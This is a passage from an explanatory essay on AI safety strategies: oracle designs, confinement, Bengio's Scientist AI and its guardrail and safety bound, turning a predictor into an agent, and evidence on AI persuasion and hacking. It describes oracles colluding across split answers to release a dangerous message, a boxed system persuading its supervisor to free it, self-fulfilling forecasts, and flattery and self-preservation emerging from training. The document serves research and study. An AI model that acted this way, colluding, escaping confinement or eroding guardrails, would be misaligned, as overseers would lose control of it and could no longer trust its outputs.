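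The counterfactual oracle is thus less accurate about the world its readers live in. This is a drawback for an investor, but it helps anyone who wants a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks hope to prevent what the oracle predicts. They therefore need a forecast of what would happen without the warning.

The design also has practical drawbacks. The oracle learns only from erasures, so if one question in 100 leads to an erasure, it gets one training example per 100 questions. A question about whether a medical treatment works is useful only if someone would test the treatment even after an erasure. After an erasure, operators must not ask a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle could anticipate that they would read the second one's answer. Its forecast would then no longer describe a world without any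 oracle's influence. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* avoids some of these problems by placing the erasures only in the imagined world in which the system plans its answer.

**The low-bandwidth oracle** chooses from a list of answers that people believe to be safe. Designers might estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and put only shorter messages on the list. People read every answer, and their reaction can change which answer is correct. The problem is worst when naming an unlikely outcome makes it likely, as when investors rush to buy the share that the oracle picks. The design therefore works best for questions where publishing the answer does not affect which answer is correct.

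People can also use this design for questions that have no obvious right answer. To find the best of several research projects, they could fund the project the oracle picks and another picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its pick turned out.

Combining several short answers can defeat the purpose of limiting their length. Suppose designers trust messages of up to five bits but need to choose among 1,024 possibilities, which takes ten. They could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the rest. This is safe if they can check the first half of the answer and reward the first oracle before they consult the second. But if they can check only the complete answer, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message, and both would gain from the release that followed. A single oracle that cared about its total reward over many questions could do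 the same by itself.

Both designs therefore rely on the oracle caring only about its reward for the current question, as well as on restricted affordances. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume this, but training may produce a system with a different goal. The counterfactual oracle would then lose its main protection, because a system that valued escape for its own sake would give up the reward to escape. A short list of safe answers would still limit what such a system could do with any one question.

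### When people act on the answers

The main objection to confinement is that people consult an oracle to act on its answers, and a more capable oracle may be more persuasive. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) repeats the warning from *Thinking inside the box* that isolation guarantees little if the isolated system is misaligned. In informal role-playing experiments, people who played the confined AI often persuaded a supervisor to let them out. These experiments are weak evidence about real systems, but they show that a supervisor's resolve is an unreliable safeguard.

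An oracle can also do harm when its only aim is accuracy. Suppose that depositors read its forecast of whether a bank will fail. If it reports a 5% chance, they stay calm and the chance is 5%, but if it reports 99%, they withdraw their money and the chance becomes 99%. Either forecast is correct once published. But the logarithmic penalty that developers commonly use to train classifiers favours the 99% forecast, which ruins the bank. The average penalty is about 0.06 for that forecast and 0.20 for the other, because a near-certain event is easier to predict.

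*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) proposes that an oracle should report a set of estimates in such cases. The set has to remain consistent after people react to it, and a fixed mathematical rule selects it, so the oracle cannot choose among self-fulfilling forecasts to its own advantage. However, a set is vaguer than a single estimate, and a depositor who learns that the risk could be anywhere in a wide range still has to decide whether to withdraw.

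Another reply is to design the setup so that the system gains nothing from the outside world. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) describes one such design, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI). The system runs on a computer in a sealed room with one operator. It prints short texts on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. It tries to maximise only the rewards of the current session, which ends as soon as the operator opens the door. Anything the operator does outside comes too late to affect those rewards, so the system has no reason to seek power there. A later version, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), gives a formal argument that, under a stated assumption, the system probably loses any such ambition in the long run. The algorithm needs far too much computation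 to build as described, and the result covers only the system's motives. The answers the operator remembers after leaving the room could still be wrong or help someone do harm.

People can also limit an oracle to questions whose answers they can check. Whether a mathematical statement is true does not depend on who reads the answer, and people can use a computer to verify a fully written-out proof without trusting its source. They cannot check advice on politics or war this way. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* also raises the problem that advice that helps a defender may give that defender the means to sabotage an attacker, so somebody has to decide whom the oracle should serve.

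All these designs are meant to make a finished superintelligence safe by controlling its surroundings or its rewards. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) draw on the idea of cutting an oracle off from the effects of its answers, but apply it earlier. They would train the system inside the box, so that it is unlikely to develop preferences about the outside world.

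## The case for building AI without goals

Bengio's group expects a system trained in this way to lack preferences because the group believes that unwanted goals come from training. In the essay on misbehaving agents, Bengio traces these goals to two standard methods. Developers first train a model to imitate human text, so it picks up patterns of persuasion and self-preservation along with the facts. They then use reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring behaviour more likely through trial and error. They reward correct solutions, completed tasks and answers that human raters like, and after training the model behaves as if it were still being rewarded.

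Raters often prefer an answer that agrees with them to one that is true, so a model trained on their ratings learns to flatter them, although nobody set that as a goal. Self-preservation can arise in a similar way, because a system has to keep running to complete almost any task. Bengio expects such behaviour to grow more serious as models become more capable, since a larger model with more training is better at finding whatever earns reward.

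If goals come from imitation and reward, a system that learns without either should not acquire them. Fornasiere and colleagues compare such a system to the law of gravity, which predicts that an apple will fall regardless of who is under the tree. The system would learn only to explain a fixed body of data, and nobody would reward it for the effects of its answers, so it would not prefer one effect to another. The comparison shows that prediction without preference is possible. But a physical law is a formula that people can read, whereas a trained network is a large set of numbers that might do something besides predict. Most of the argument therefore concerns the training process.

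In their 2026 safety paper, Bengio and colleagues make that argument for the Predictor, the central component of Scientist AI. The Predictor takes a statement, sometimes with context, and returns the probability that the statement is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, it returns 0.05 for the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030.

### Separating claims from facts

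Before training, developers would convert every text into one of two kinds of record, a step Bengio's group calls contextualization. A factual record states a direct measurement, the output of a computer program or a proven result. Anything that is not clearly a fact becomes a "communication act", which records that somebody said it, with the source and date. For example, a flat-Earth website's claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards would be recorded as a statement the website made in 2025, so the record is true even though the claim is false.

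Fornasiere and colleagues imagine an internet flooded with pages saying that the Earth is flat. An ordinary language model trained on those pages would tend to repeat the claim. The Predictor would learn more about the people who make the claim, but would not assign it a higher probability.

People would ask the Predictor questions in the factual form, so that it estimates whether *X* is true rather than what somebody would say about *X*. But few records outside science and mathematics are in that form. The design therefore requires the training process to consider "*X* is true" as a possible explanation whenever a record says that somebody claimed *X*. The researchers expect training to favor factual explanations because one fact, such as a compound's toxicity, can explain what many people say in different places and languages.

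The danger is that the model learns to treat "*X* is true" as meaning "well-informed people would say *X*". These readings differ only where well-informed people are wrong, so the data must contain enough evidence to expose their mistakes. Bengio and colleagues treat the intended reading as an assumption that developers should test, for instance by asking the model about the same claim in both forms and in several translations.

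Bengio's group has listed requirements for contextualization but has not supplied a finished algorithm for sorting the world's text, and it expects occasional errors. These could be serious because training treats any record labeled factual as certain, so the Predictor would have to explain a mislabeled false claim as if it were true. The safety argument also applies only to a Predictor trained on contextualized data from the start, so developers could not rely on it if they adapted an existing language model.

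### Estimating what the evidence supports

The Predictor's target is the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability that results from starting with a prior belief and updating it on all the evidence. Suppose that a food additive is initially as likely to be safe as harmful. Its manufacturer says that it is safe, which the company would do 90% of the time if that were true and 60% of the time if it were false. The odds become 0.9 to 0.6, or a 60% chance that the additive is safe. An independent laboratory then finds no harm, a result with a 90% chance if the additive is safe and a 10% chance if it is not. The odds are now

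(0.9 × 0.9) : (0.6 × 0.1) = 13.5 : 1,

or a 93% chance of safety. The company's statement counts as evidence, but only as much as its record deserves.

The Predictor would have to do this across a vast range of possible causal explanations, with a prior that favours shorter ones. Nobody can do that calculation exactly, so developers would instead train a neural network with a penalty that falls to zero only when all its answers match the posterior. Bengio and colleagues call such answers "honest" because they depend on the prior and the data, not on the effects they might have. An honest answer can still be wrong if the data are poor.

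For difficult questions, a second component, the Explainer, suggests intermediate statements, like the steps in a proof sketch. The Predictor estimates how likely each statement is, and the system averages the results over several sets of statements. Fornasiere's group argues that the Explainer need not be neutral because the Predictor checks its suggestions. This check protects against false statements better than against omissions, since a one-sided selection of true statements can also mislead.

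Bengio and colleagues (2025) argue that this kind of system becomes safer with more computing power, because there is only one correct target and more computation brings the network closer to it. They contrast this with evidence that current systems become more prone to deception as developers train them with more computing power.

### Training without regard to consequences

A predictor can be accurate and still cause harm, as the earlier bank forecast example shows. Developers would encourage this if they rewarded the predictor for forecasts that came true after publication.

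Consequence-invariant training is meant to remove that incentive. Developers fix the data before training starts. They may not use the effects of the Predictor's answers, whether real or predicted, to reward it, adjust it or choose between saved versions. This applies even to good effects, so developers may not reward answers for making people healthier. They may record what happened after an answer and include it in the data for a later training run, but they may not keep one version because its forecasts led to better results. The rule would be demanding for a company that normally chooses products by how customers respond.

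The Predictor still has to predict consequences, including those of its own answers. Developers would therefore train it on questions such as "If the system answered 20%, how likely would the event be?", using many different percentages. Fornasiere and colleagues describe evaluating such questions accurately as an open problem. To answer a user, ordinary software would look for a number that remained correct after people reacted to it. If there were several, as there were for the bank, the software would choose by a written, auditable rule, such as preferring the least harmful.

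The 2026 paper also defines consequence-invariance mathematically. The definition swaps future outcomes that the prior treats alike and requires the training process to treat the swapped versions alike too. In one example, a number moves up or down by one at each step. A published forecast of an upward move affects the chance of that move, but only between 25% and 75%. If nothing in the prior distinguishes up from down, a consequence-invariant Predictor that pulled the number towards +5 would have to pull it equally towards −5, so it could not steer the number to +5 from every starting point.

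It could still steer the number to zero, because zero is its own mirror image. The researchers have not worked out how much protection the condition gives for complicated real events, which may have few such mirror images. They apply the condition to the training process and not to every Predictor along the way, since a half-trained network will make lopsided errors by accident.

The Predictor is also stateless, meaning its answer depends only on the current question and context. It keeps no memory of earlier conversations, which makes a plan spread over many of them harder to carry out. But the same network answers every question, so a bias in its weights could still affect all the answers consistently.

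### Releasing an answer through a guardrail

A Predictor without goals would answer a question about making poison just as it would answer one about the weather. Before releasing an answer, the surrounding software therefore uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of a specified harm if the answer is released and if no answer is given. It compares the two probabilities as log-odds, defined for a probability *p* as ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)]. If releasing the answer would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a set amount, the software withholds it.

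In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a procedure would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55%, then estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm. If the chance of harm without an answer is 1%, answering would raise the log-odds of harm from −4.60 to −0.85, an increase of 3.75. With a threshold of, say, 0.1, the user would get no prediction.

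Log-odds are useful for rare disasters because they show relative changes. An increase from one in a million to two in a million is tiny as a probability but adds 0.69 to the log-odds. However, small increases can accumulate. If 100 answers each added 0.09, each would stay below a threshold of 0.1. If the increases added up, the total would be 9, enough to raise a chance of one in a million to about 0.8%.

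Designers need a separate limit on the total risk over a whole period of use. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that checking each answer does not guarantee that the total stays within that limit. They also assume that silence is the safe choice, which may not be true for a doctor in an emergency.

### The safety bound

The Predictor supplies both the answer and the estimate of harm, so a fault in it could disable the guardrail. The researchers call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the specified harm by more than the total limit, compared with never answering. To cause the harms they have in mind, the Predictor would have to underestimate the risk in a coordinated way, usually across many questions.

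To estimate how often training would produce such a Predictor, they sort all possible Predictors into bands according to how far their answers are from the posterior overall. Two quantities then matter:

- **R_shell** is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the network's weights are random.
- **C_bad** is a limit on how many times larger training can make the dangerous share within a band.

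The main theorem is that, at every step of training,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

The proof is short. Within each band, the dangerous share starts at no more than R_shell, and training multiplies it by at most C_bad, so it ends at no more than R_shell × C_bad. The overall probability is an average across the bands, so it has the same upper bound.

Nobody has measured C_bad or R_shell for a real system, but invented numbers show how the bound behaves:

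| R_shell | C_bad | Product | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹² | 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | At most a one-in-a-billion chance |
| 10⁻⁴ | 100 | 0.01 | At most a 1% chance |
| 10⁻² | 100 | 1 | No information |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁷ | 10 | No information |

The last two rows give no information because no probability can exceed 1. The theorem would also hold for a training method that always produced a dangerous Predictor, provided C_bad was finite. The product would then be at least 1. The case for safety therefore depends on showing that the product is small, which the theorem does not do.

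The researchers expect R_shell to be small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. They imagine the Predictor as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 users, with 100 critical moments in each user's conversations. If one Predictor in 100 made the wrong judgement at any given moment, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 errors would be

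(10⁻²)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

They offer this figure only for a sense of scale, and the theorem does not assume that errors are independent. Independence is also doubtful because one network makes all 10,000 judgements, so a single blind spot, such as a failure to recognise slow manipulation, could cause every error. If one Predictor in 100 had that blind spot, R_shell would be at least 10⁻², and a hundredfold increase during training would make the bound useless.

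An appendix to the 2026 paper gives a geometric version of the argument. Suppose that a Predictor in a given band has a fixed total error, measured by squaring its deviations from the posterior, and that this error is spread evenly in all directions over *d* questions. If *m* of them matter for a particular harm, their average share of the error is *s* = *m*/*d*. The chance that their share reaches some higher level *v* is at most

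exp{−(*d*/2) × [*v* ln(*v*/*s*) + (1 − *v*) ln((1 − *v*)/(1 − *s*))]}.

With 10,000 questions, 100 of them relevant, and danger starting at a 10% share, this comes to about 10⁻³¹⁴. But the calculation assumes that errors are spread evenly. Bengio and colleagues note that the protection can collapse if harmful errors lie in directions where networks can vary easily with little change in their overall score.

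A commenter on Bengio and colleagues' summary of their 2025 paper imagined developers drawing random networks until one predicted well, and doubted that people would consider this safer than ordinary training. Random drawing leaves the dangerous share within each band unchanged, so C_bad is 1 and the bound is R_shell alone. Anyone who thinks this method would be dangerous must therefore doubt that R_shell is tiny.

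The argument that C_bad is small rests on consequence-invariance. If training contains no signal about the effects of answers, it does not directly favour dangerous Predictors. It could still favour them by accident if features that improve prediction also make a Predictor dangerous. For example, detailed knowledge of deceptive people may help a Predictor forecast their behaviour, but could also make coordinated deception easier. Consequence-invariance makes a large C_bad less likely, but does not provide an estimate of its size.

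### What is proved and what is assumed

| Part of the argument | Basis |
|---|---|
| The probability of danger is at most C_bad × R_shell | Proof, given the definitions and a finite C_bad |
| The exact posterior is consequence-invariant | Proof |
| The Predictor approaches the posterior with enough computation | Assumption |
| Factual statements keep their intended meaning | Assumption, with informal arguments |
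| R_shell is small for serious harms | Informal argument |
| C_bad is small | Informal argument from consequence-invariance |
| The guardrail would keep total risk low if it used the exact posterior | Assumption to check for each use |
| The prior and the data do not favour a harmful outcome | Requirement |
| Developers can contextualize the training data | Requirement, with no finished algorithm |

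The 2026 paper also includes a simpler result for readers who doubt the claim about C_bad. If the Predictor approaches the posterior, and the guardrail would be adequate with the exact posterior, the finished system becomes safe in the limit of unlimited computation. But the result does not cover the imperfect Predictors that training produces before that limit, and every real Predictor will be imperfect.

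Both results measure danger by the posterior's estimate of harm. If the data contain no hint of a hazard, the guardrail may miss it and the bound will not count it. The bound also does not cover misuse or ordinary mistakes. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) accordingly calls the argument "a formal case resting on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee".

### Whether a predictor is already an agent

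Some critics doubt that the line between predicting and acting is clear enough to support any of this. When Bengio's group posted a summary of its 2025 paper on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, one commenter gave the example of a system that classifies chess moves by quality. The system is a classifier when a person reads its ratings, but the same network becomes a chess player when a program plays the highest-rated move. The commenter therefore thought Bengio and colleagues had drawn too sharp a distinction.

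Another participant, speaking personally and not for Bengio, replied that agency is a matter of degree and depends mainly on training. Training is more likely to produce a dangerous agent when it rewards outcomes, when those outcomes are further in the future, and when the system gets frequent feedback from the world. An extreme case would be a system that takes many actions a second over several years and is rewarded based on a company's share price. Reinforcement learning for current language models is much less extreme. Systems whose training scores each answer directly, regardless of what happens afterwards, are at the other end of the range.

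The critic agreed that there was a spectrum of agency and that Scientist AI would probably move towards the less agentic end, but expected its safeguards to fail at superhuman ability. They argued that a system that predicts agents over long periods has to learn how agents achieve their goals, and might apply that knowledge to itself. The defender accepted that the safer kind of training could produce an agent, either by accident or because developers trained the system to copy a powerful agent's outputs, but thought this much less likely than with training that directly rewards outcomes.

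A stronger objection in the same discussion was that any system becomes an agent once people act on its answers. The defender replied that an agent chooses its outputs to produce a result, so it will change them if people plan to respond differently. If the owner of the chess classifier decided to play whichever move it rated worst, an agent trying to win would give the worst rating to the best move it had found. The classifier's ratings would stay the same, because they depend only on the position on the board.

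This is a good reason to treat the two differently. People who distrust a real predictor can change how they use it without having to outwit it. But the reply holds only if developers have succeeded in building such a predictor, and even then not every use is safe. Another commenter pointed out that someone might ask an oracle what code to put in a robot and then install whatever it suggested. The oracle's answers would then shape events even if it had no goal of shaping them.

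The critic also worried that several theories of the world might fit the data equally well, leaving a superintelligent system free to choose the one that gave the answers it favoured. Fornasiere and colleagues answer that the system should average over such theories. If two equally likely theories give an event chances of 90% and 10%, the Predictor should report 50%. The exact posterior leaves no room for choice, but an approximation could give one theory too much weight without people noticing.

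### Turning a predictor into an agent

Both sides accept that people could build an agent around a predictor. They would need only a short program that stores a goal, lists possible actions and queries the predictor for each action's chance of achieving the goal. The program then carries out the action most likely to succeed, records what happens and queries the predictor again with the new information.

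Suppose the goal is to deliver a package by Friday. The Predictor estimates the chance of on-time delivery at 20% if the sender waits, 40% if the sender calls the carrier and 70% if the sender switches carriers. The program switches carriers and, when the new one turns out to have no vans, queries the Predictor about the remaining options. It could also plan ahead by comparing whole sequences of actions. With ten possible actions at each of five steps, there are 100,000 sequences. The Predictor reports its actual estimates and stores nothing between queries, but the program stores the goal and a record of earlier steps, so the whole system pursues an outcome.

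In the 2025 paper, Bengio's group warns that somebody could do this deliberately, for example to build a weapon, by repeatedly asking what to do next and feeding back the result of each action. The defender in the LessWrong discussion thought this kind of feedback loop could be as dangerous as reinforcement learning over long periods, but worried less about an oracle that produced a single plan for people to follow. The critic was less sure, and suspected that people could create an agent by accident wherever an oracle's answers regularly led to action.

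Fornasiere and colleagues suggest two restrictions for a public version of Scientist AI. Users could ask only about facts, and they could not ask how an agent would behave, such as what an expert chemist would do in their place. These rules would not stop the delivery program, because "The package will arrive by Friday if the sender switches carriers" is a factual statement about an action's result. A guardrail would have to recognise when a series of such questions was leading to harm, even if each looked innocent.

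For tasks that require action, Bengio and colleagues would put the agency in separate code that people can inspect. This is an advantage over an agent trained with rewards, whose goals may be hidden in its weights. In their design, the Predictor could use tools such as databases, but only to improve its answer to the current question. If developers then trained it on how well the whole agent performed, its training would again depend on the consequences of its answers, and the safety argument would no longer apply.

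### Progress towards a working system

Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. In March 2026 Fornasiere and colleagues described the system as work in progress and planned to evaluate each component as they built it. The safety paper later that year reported no experiments. It proposed further training an existing language model on contextualized data with the Scientist AI objective, then looking for improvements in safety and reasoning. LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chipmaker Nvidia had donated computing resources, and that it planned to use them to train and evaluate the core components at scale.

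## Whether limiting one factor is enough while the others grow

A strategy that restricts one factor usually leaves the other two free to grow. LawZero, for example, wants its Predictor to become more intelligent, and a cap on training does not stop companies from giving existing models more tools and accounts. Whether a restriction keeps working as the others grow depends on how the factors combine, and three simple models lead to very different conclusions.

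### Threshold, product and coupled models

The threshold model is the simplest reading of the claim that danger requires all three factors. In this model, a catastrophe is possible only if intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness are each above their own threshold. A firm limit that keeps any one of them below its threshold would therefore prevent catastrophe permanently, however much the others grow.

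The product model multiplies the three factors to get danger. If each factor is 1 today, danger is also 1, and it falls to 0.1 if developers cut affordances to a tenth. If intelligence then triples every year and nothing else changes, danger after *t* years is 0.1 × 3ᵗ. It returns to 1 when 3ᵗ = 10, which takes ln 10 ÷ ln 3, or about 2.1 years.

In the coupled model, a more intelligent system can do more with the same means, so its effective affordances rise in proportion to its intelligence. Danger is then 0.1 × 3ᵗ × 3ᵗ, or 0.1 × 9ᵗ, and returns to its level before the cut in a little over a year, half the time it takes without coupling.

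| Affordances cut to | Threshold model, if this is below the line | Product model | Coupled model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth | Works for good | 2.1 years | 1.0 years |
| A thousandth | Works for good | 6.3 years | 3.1 years |
| Zero | Works for good | Works for good | Works for good, unless ability creates new means |

All these numbers are illustrative. Nobody has a unit for measuring whether intelligence has tripled, and real danger may not follow any of the three formulas. But the models show what people disagree about. To keep danger constant, developers would have to cut permissions every year to a third of their previous level in the product model, and to a ninth in the coupled model.

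The exception in the last row matters most for confinement. Suppose intelligence itself creates some affordances, which start at 1% of the original level and grow in proportion to intelligence. Even if developers withdrew every permission, danger would be 0.01 × 9ᵗ and would return to 1 after 2.1 years.

The threshold model also assumes fixed thresholds. A chess master can give up a queen at the start and still beat a beginner, because skill makes up for missing pieces. If intelligence makes up for missing affordances in the same way, the safe level of affordances falls as systems become more intelligent.

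Coupling strengthens the case for a capability cap, because the cap would also limit whatever else intelligence increases. Cutting intelligence to a third would cut danger to a third in the product model, but to a ninth in the coupled model.

### Whether ability creates means of action

Bengio and colleagues suggest that skills such as persuasion and hacking let an AI take a wider range of actions, by working through people and computer-controlled infrastructure. There is now evidence about both skills that is relevant to the coupled model.

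*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations, in which AI systems and people tried to influence participants by text. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the policy positions and did about eight hours of paid preparation. The AI systems still moved opinion 4.6 percentage points further. In a test with real money, an AI system increased donations to Save the Children by more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did.

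The researchers also tested something close to an affordance limit by restricting the AI to replies of human length and speed. Without this restriction, it wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. The AI lost its entire lead over debaters who had practised against it when it was restricted.

That restriction was much less effective than the product model predicts. The AI's replies were less than a fifth as long and far slower, but its effect on opinion fell by less than a third, from about 14 percentage points to about 10. Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuasion rose with the logarithm of the number of factual claims in a conversation, so each extra claim added less than the one before. The limit also applied to each conversation separately, and an operator could run thousands at once.

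But people have to take part in such a conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The other two used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. Since a chatbot cannot force anyone into an open debate, the researchers think survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies.

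Other evidence suggests that persuasive ability does not automatically give a system influence. Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants five to ten months later and found that the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. They add that logins and identity checks still limit whom an AI system can reach. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that every political campaign and intelligence agency can now use these systems, yet finds no sign of superhuman persuasion outside studies. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings…*, Linch (2026) agrees but warns that persuasive ability is unusually hard to measure.

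These findings are more reassuring about elections than about a confined system. An oracle's operators have asked for its answer and will read it carefully, so their situation is closer to the open conversation than to the covert one. The system might need to persuade only one of them, and only for long enough to do something irreversible, so the effect's fading within months would not matter.

Binder (2026), in *Persuasion as Market Making*, gives a reason to expect this risk to grow with intelligence. The easiest way to persuade people is to find a deal that benefits both sides and show them good evidence for it. A more intelligent system would find more of these deals, so its power to persuade would grow even if it never manipulated anyone. The argument is theoretical, but it applies well to an oracle, which has useful knowledge to offer even if it has no money.

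Hacking gives clearer evidence of coupling, because an exploit, which is a way of using a software flaw, can give an attacker access that nobody granted. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen sets of tests, most of which measure how well AI systems build exploits. It put Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026, about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. In one set of tests, the model had up to eight attempts at each of 405 programs that manage cryptocurrency and that attackers had previously exploited. It broke into all of them in simulation. A system that could do this to programs still in use would be able to use its intelligence to get money directly.

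The evidence on finding new flaws is weaker. In May 2026, 21 organisations recorded serious flaws at a rate 262% above their 2025 baseline. But many companies had just gained access to Mythos and were spending far more on searching for flaws, so earlier models might have found many of the same ones with the same budget. In curl, one of the most heavily checked software libraries, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Good maintenance can therefore keep even a very capable system from gaining new affordances, at least for a while.

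The coupled model fits hacking best, provided that the system can reach flawed software. For persuasion, the link between ability and means of action depends on whether people are paying attention. None of these studies tested a system on a sealed machine with a few cautious readers, where supporters of confinement would expect the link to be weakest.

### Whether ability brings goals

The essay *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* argues that a good answer can introduce goals that the model giving it lacks. Its example is a text predictor that has no goals, keeps no memory between questions and can do only about ten seconds' worth of human thinking at a time. Its owner asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and it suggests buying them online. When the owner asks for a better way, it writes a short program that would prompt the model for a list of ideas,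 prompt it for code to carry out each idea, and run the code.

That program is a simple agent with the goal of getting paperclips, although the owner never asked for an agent and the model had no goal of becoming one. If the owner ran it, it might crash or place a dozen orders. In the essay's worst case, the program calls copies of the model, which improve the program until it becomes a self-improving system that nobody controls.

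The model proposes an agent because agents are good at getting things done. The tiger in the title is "optimality", or skill at finding what works, and agents are only the means by which it does harm. Banning further calls to the same model would not solve the problem, since the model could recommend a different one. If the essay is right, better predictors will propose more effective agents, and goal-directedness will rise with intelligence even if nobody trains a model to have goals.

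But a system can get better at prediction without developing preferences. The disease classifier does not start to prefer one diagnosis as it becomes more accurate, and Bengio and colleagues expect the same of Scientist AI if its training succeeds. Scientist AI is also meant to judge statements, so it might accurately confirm that the paperclip program would work, but only after somebody had written the program and asked.

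The danger in the story also depends on the owner, who reads the program and decides not to run it. That decision is easy because the model isn't trying to change the owner's mind. According to the essay, refusing would be much harder with an agent that had the goal of getting its code run. A goalless predictor is therefore safer than an agent, even if it sometimes proposes one, provided that no computer carries out its answers automatically.

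Another reply is that even if AI systems do develop goals, catastrophe need not follow. In *Superintelligence* and earlier work, Bostrom argued that power would help an agent achieve almost any goal, so many intelligent agents would probably seek it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that the usefulness of power does not show that agents will seek it, let alone that they will seek enough to permanently disempower humanity. Money would help most people achieve their goals, but most would not rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law.

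Thorstad also expects more capable systems, trained on a wider range of situations, to misunderstand their goals less often. Greater intelligence could then make goals safer, but the evidence for this is weak. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster. It answered no and gave sensible reasons. This shows moral understanding, but a much more capable agent could understand the same reasons without acting on them.

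The paperclip story is a good reason to assess the whole setup, including the user and the surrounding software, when deciding whether a system has goals, but a much weaker reason to expect a larger predictor to develop preferences of its own.

### Whether many weak agents can get past a cap

A capability cap has the opposite weakness, because it lets affordances and goals grow. In the product model, danger rises tenfold if companies give a capped system ten times the effective affordances. A cap does better in the threshold model, but only if the threshold applies to systems working together as a group, because a hundred thousand copies of a weak model might be able to do what one copy cannot.

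Extra copies help most with searching. If each of 300 agents has an independent 1% chance of finding a particular software flaw, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The real figure would be lower because copies of one model have the same blind spots. Still, Epoch AI notes that many searchers can often look for flaws in parallel, and it cites a claim by the startup AISLE that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos's ability.

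Copies help less if the task includes a step that none of them can take. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a significant improvement in multi-step attacks on simulated networks. In one simulation, according to Epoch AI, Mythos completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten.

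However, ten failures do not prove that a model cannot do a task. A model with a 5% chance of success would fail ten times in a row about 60% of the time, but would succeed at least once in 100 attempts more than 99% of the time. Failed attempts have no consequences in a simulation, whereas in a real attack they might alert the defenders. A cap based on single attempts could therefore be too lax for tasks that agents can retry without being detected.

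A limit on training compute, such as MIRI's, does not by itself limit how many copies of existing models people run. To deal with large groups of weak agents, regulators would also have to limit how many could work together or what permissions they had. Either rule would add affordance restriction to the compute limit.

A malicious user who supplies a harmful goal undermines a capability cap less than goal removal, because a capped system stays weak whatever its goal. But the user also brings intelligence and affordances. A trained chemist can correct a model's mistakes, buy materials and use a laboratory, so a model that could not carry out an attack alone might still make one possible. Regulators would therefore have to set the cap according to what a skilled person could do with the system.

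### Whether safety measures make the eventual failure worse

The product and coupled models suggest that most restrictions only buy time. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety* that buying time could be harmful. Suppose a climber who is certain to fall asks for chalk four feet off the ground. The chalk would let the climber get higher but wouldn't prevent the fall, so providing it may make the fall fatal when it would otherwise have broken a few bones.

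The argument for AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure will occur. Cappelen and colleagues define this as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is expected to be at its first failure, the worse the expected outcome.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. People should not do something if they expect it to make things worse.

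It follows that people should not adopt such safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle about which premise to reject. They exclude ordinary precautions such as sterilising surgical instruments, because sterilising does not make the instruments more dangerous over time.

The product model shows how the argument applies to confinement. Suppose developers cut affordances to a tenth, and the restriction fails completely after 2.1 years. By then intelligence has grown tenfold, so danger jumps from 1 to 10. If the system had failed at the start, without any restriction, danger would have been only 1. Goal removal has the same problem if a very intelligent predictor suddenly becomes part of an agent.

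The argument largely doesn't apply to a capability cap, because a cap stops capabilities from growing, at least until somebody lifts it. Cappelen and colleagues say their conclusion might support policies such as bans on some AI research and restrictions on hardware.

An optimist can reject the first premise and hope that safety measures will prevent the failure altogether, but the chance of success may have to be high. Suppose harm is proportional to power, power triples each year, and a safety measure that doesn't prevent the failure delays it by two years, so that it happens at a power of 27 instead of 3. The measure then reduces expected harm only if it has more than an 8/9 chance (about 89%) of preventing the failure permanently.

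Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can become reliable enough, because fallible people have to write the rules and build the safeguards. Each step towards perfect safety is also harder than the last, while causing damage takes little precision. Even if AI helped protection keep pace with danger on average, a temporary gap could still allow a disaster, and the later the gap came, the more harm it would do.

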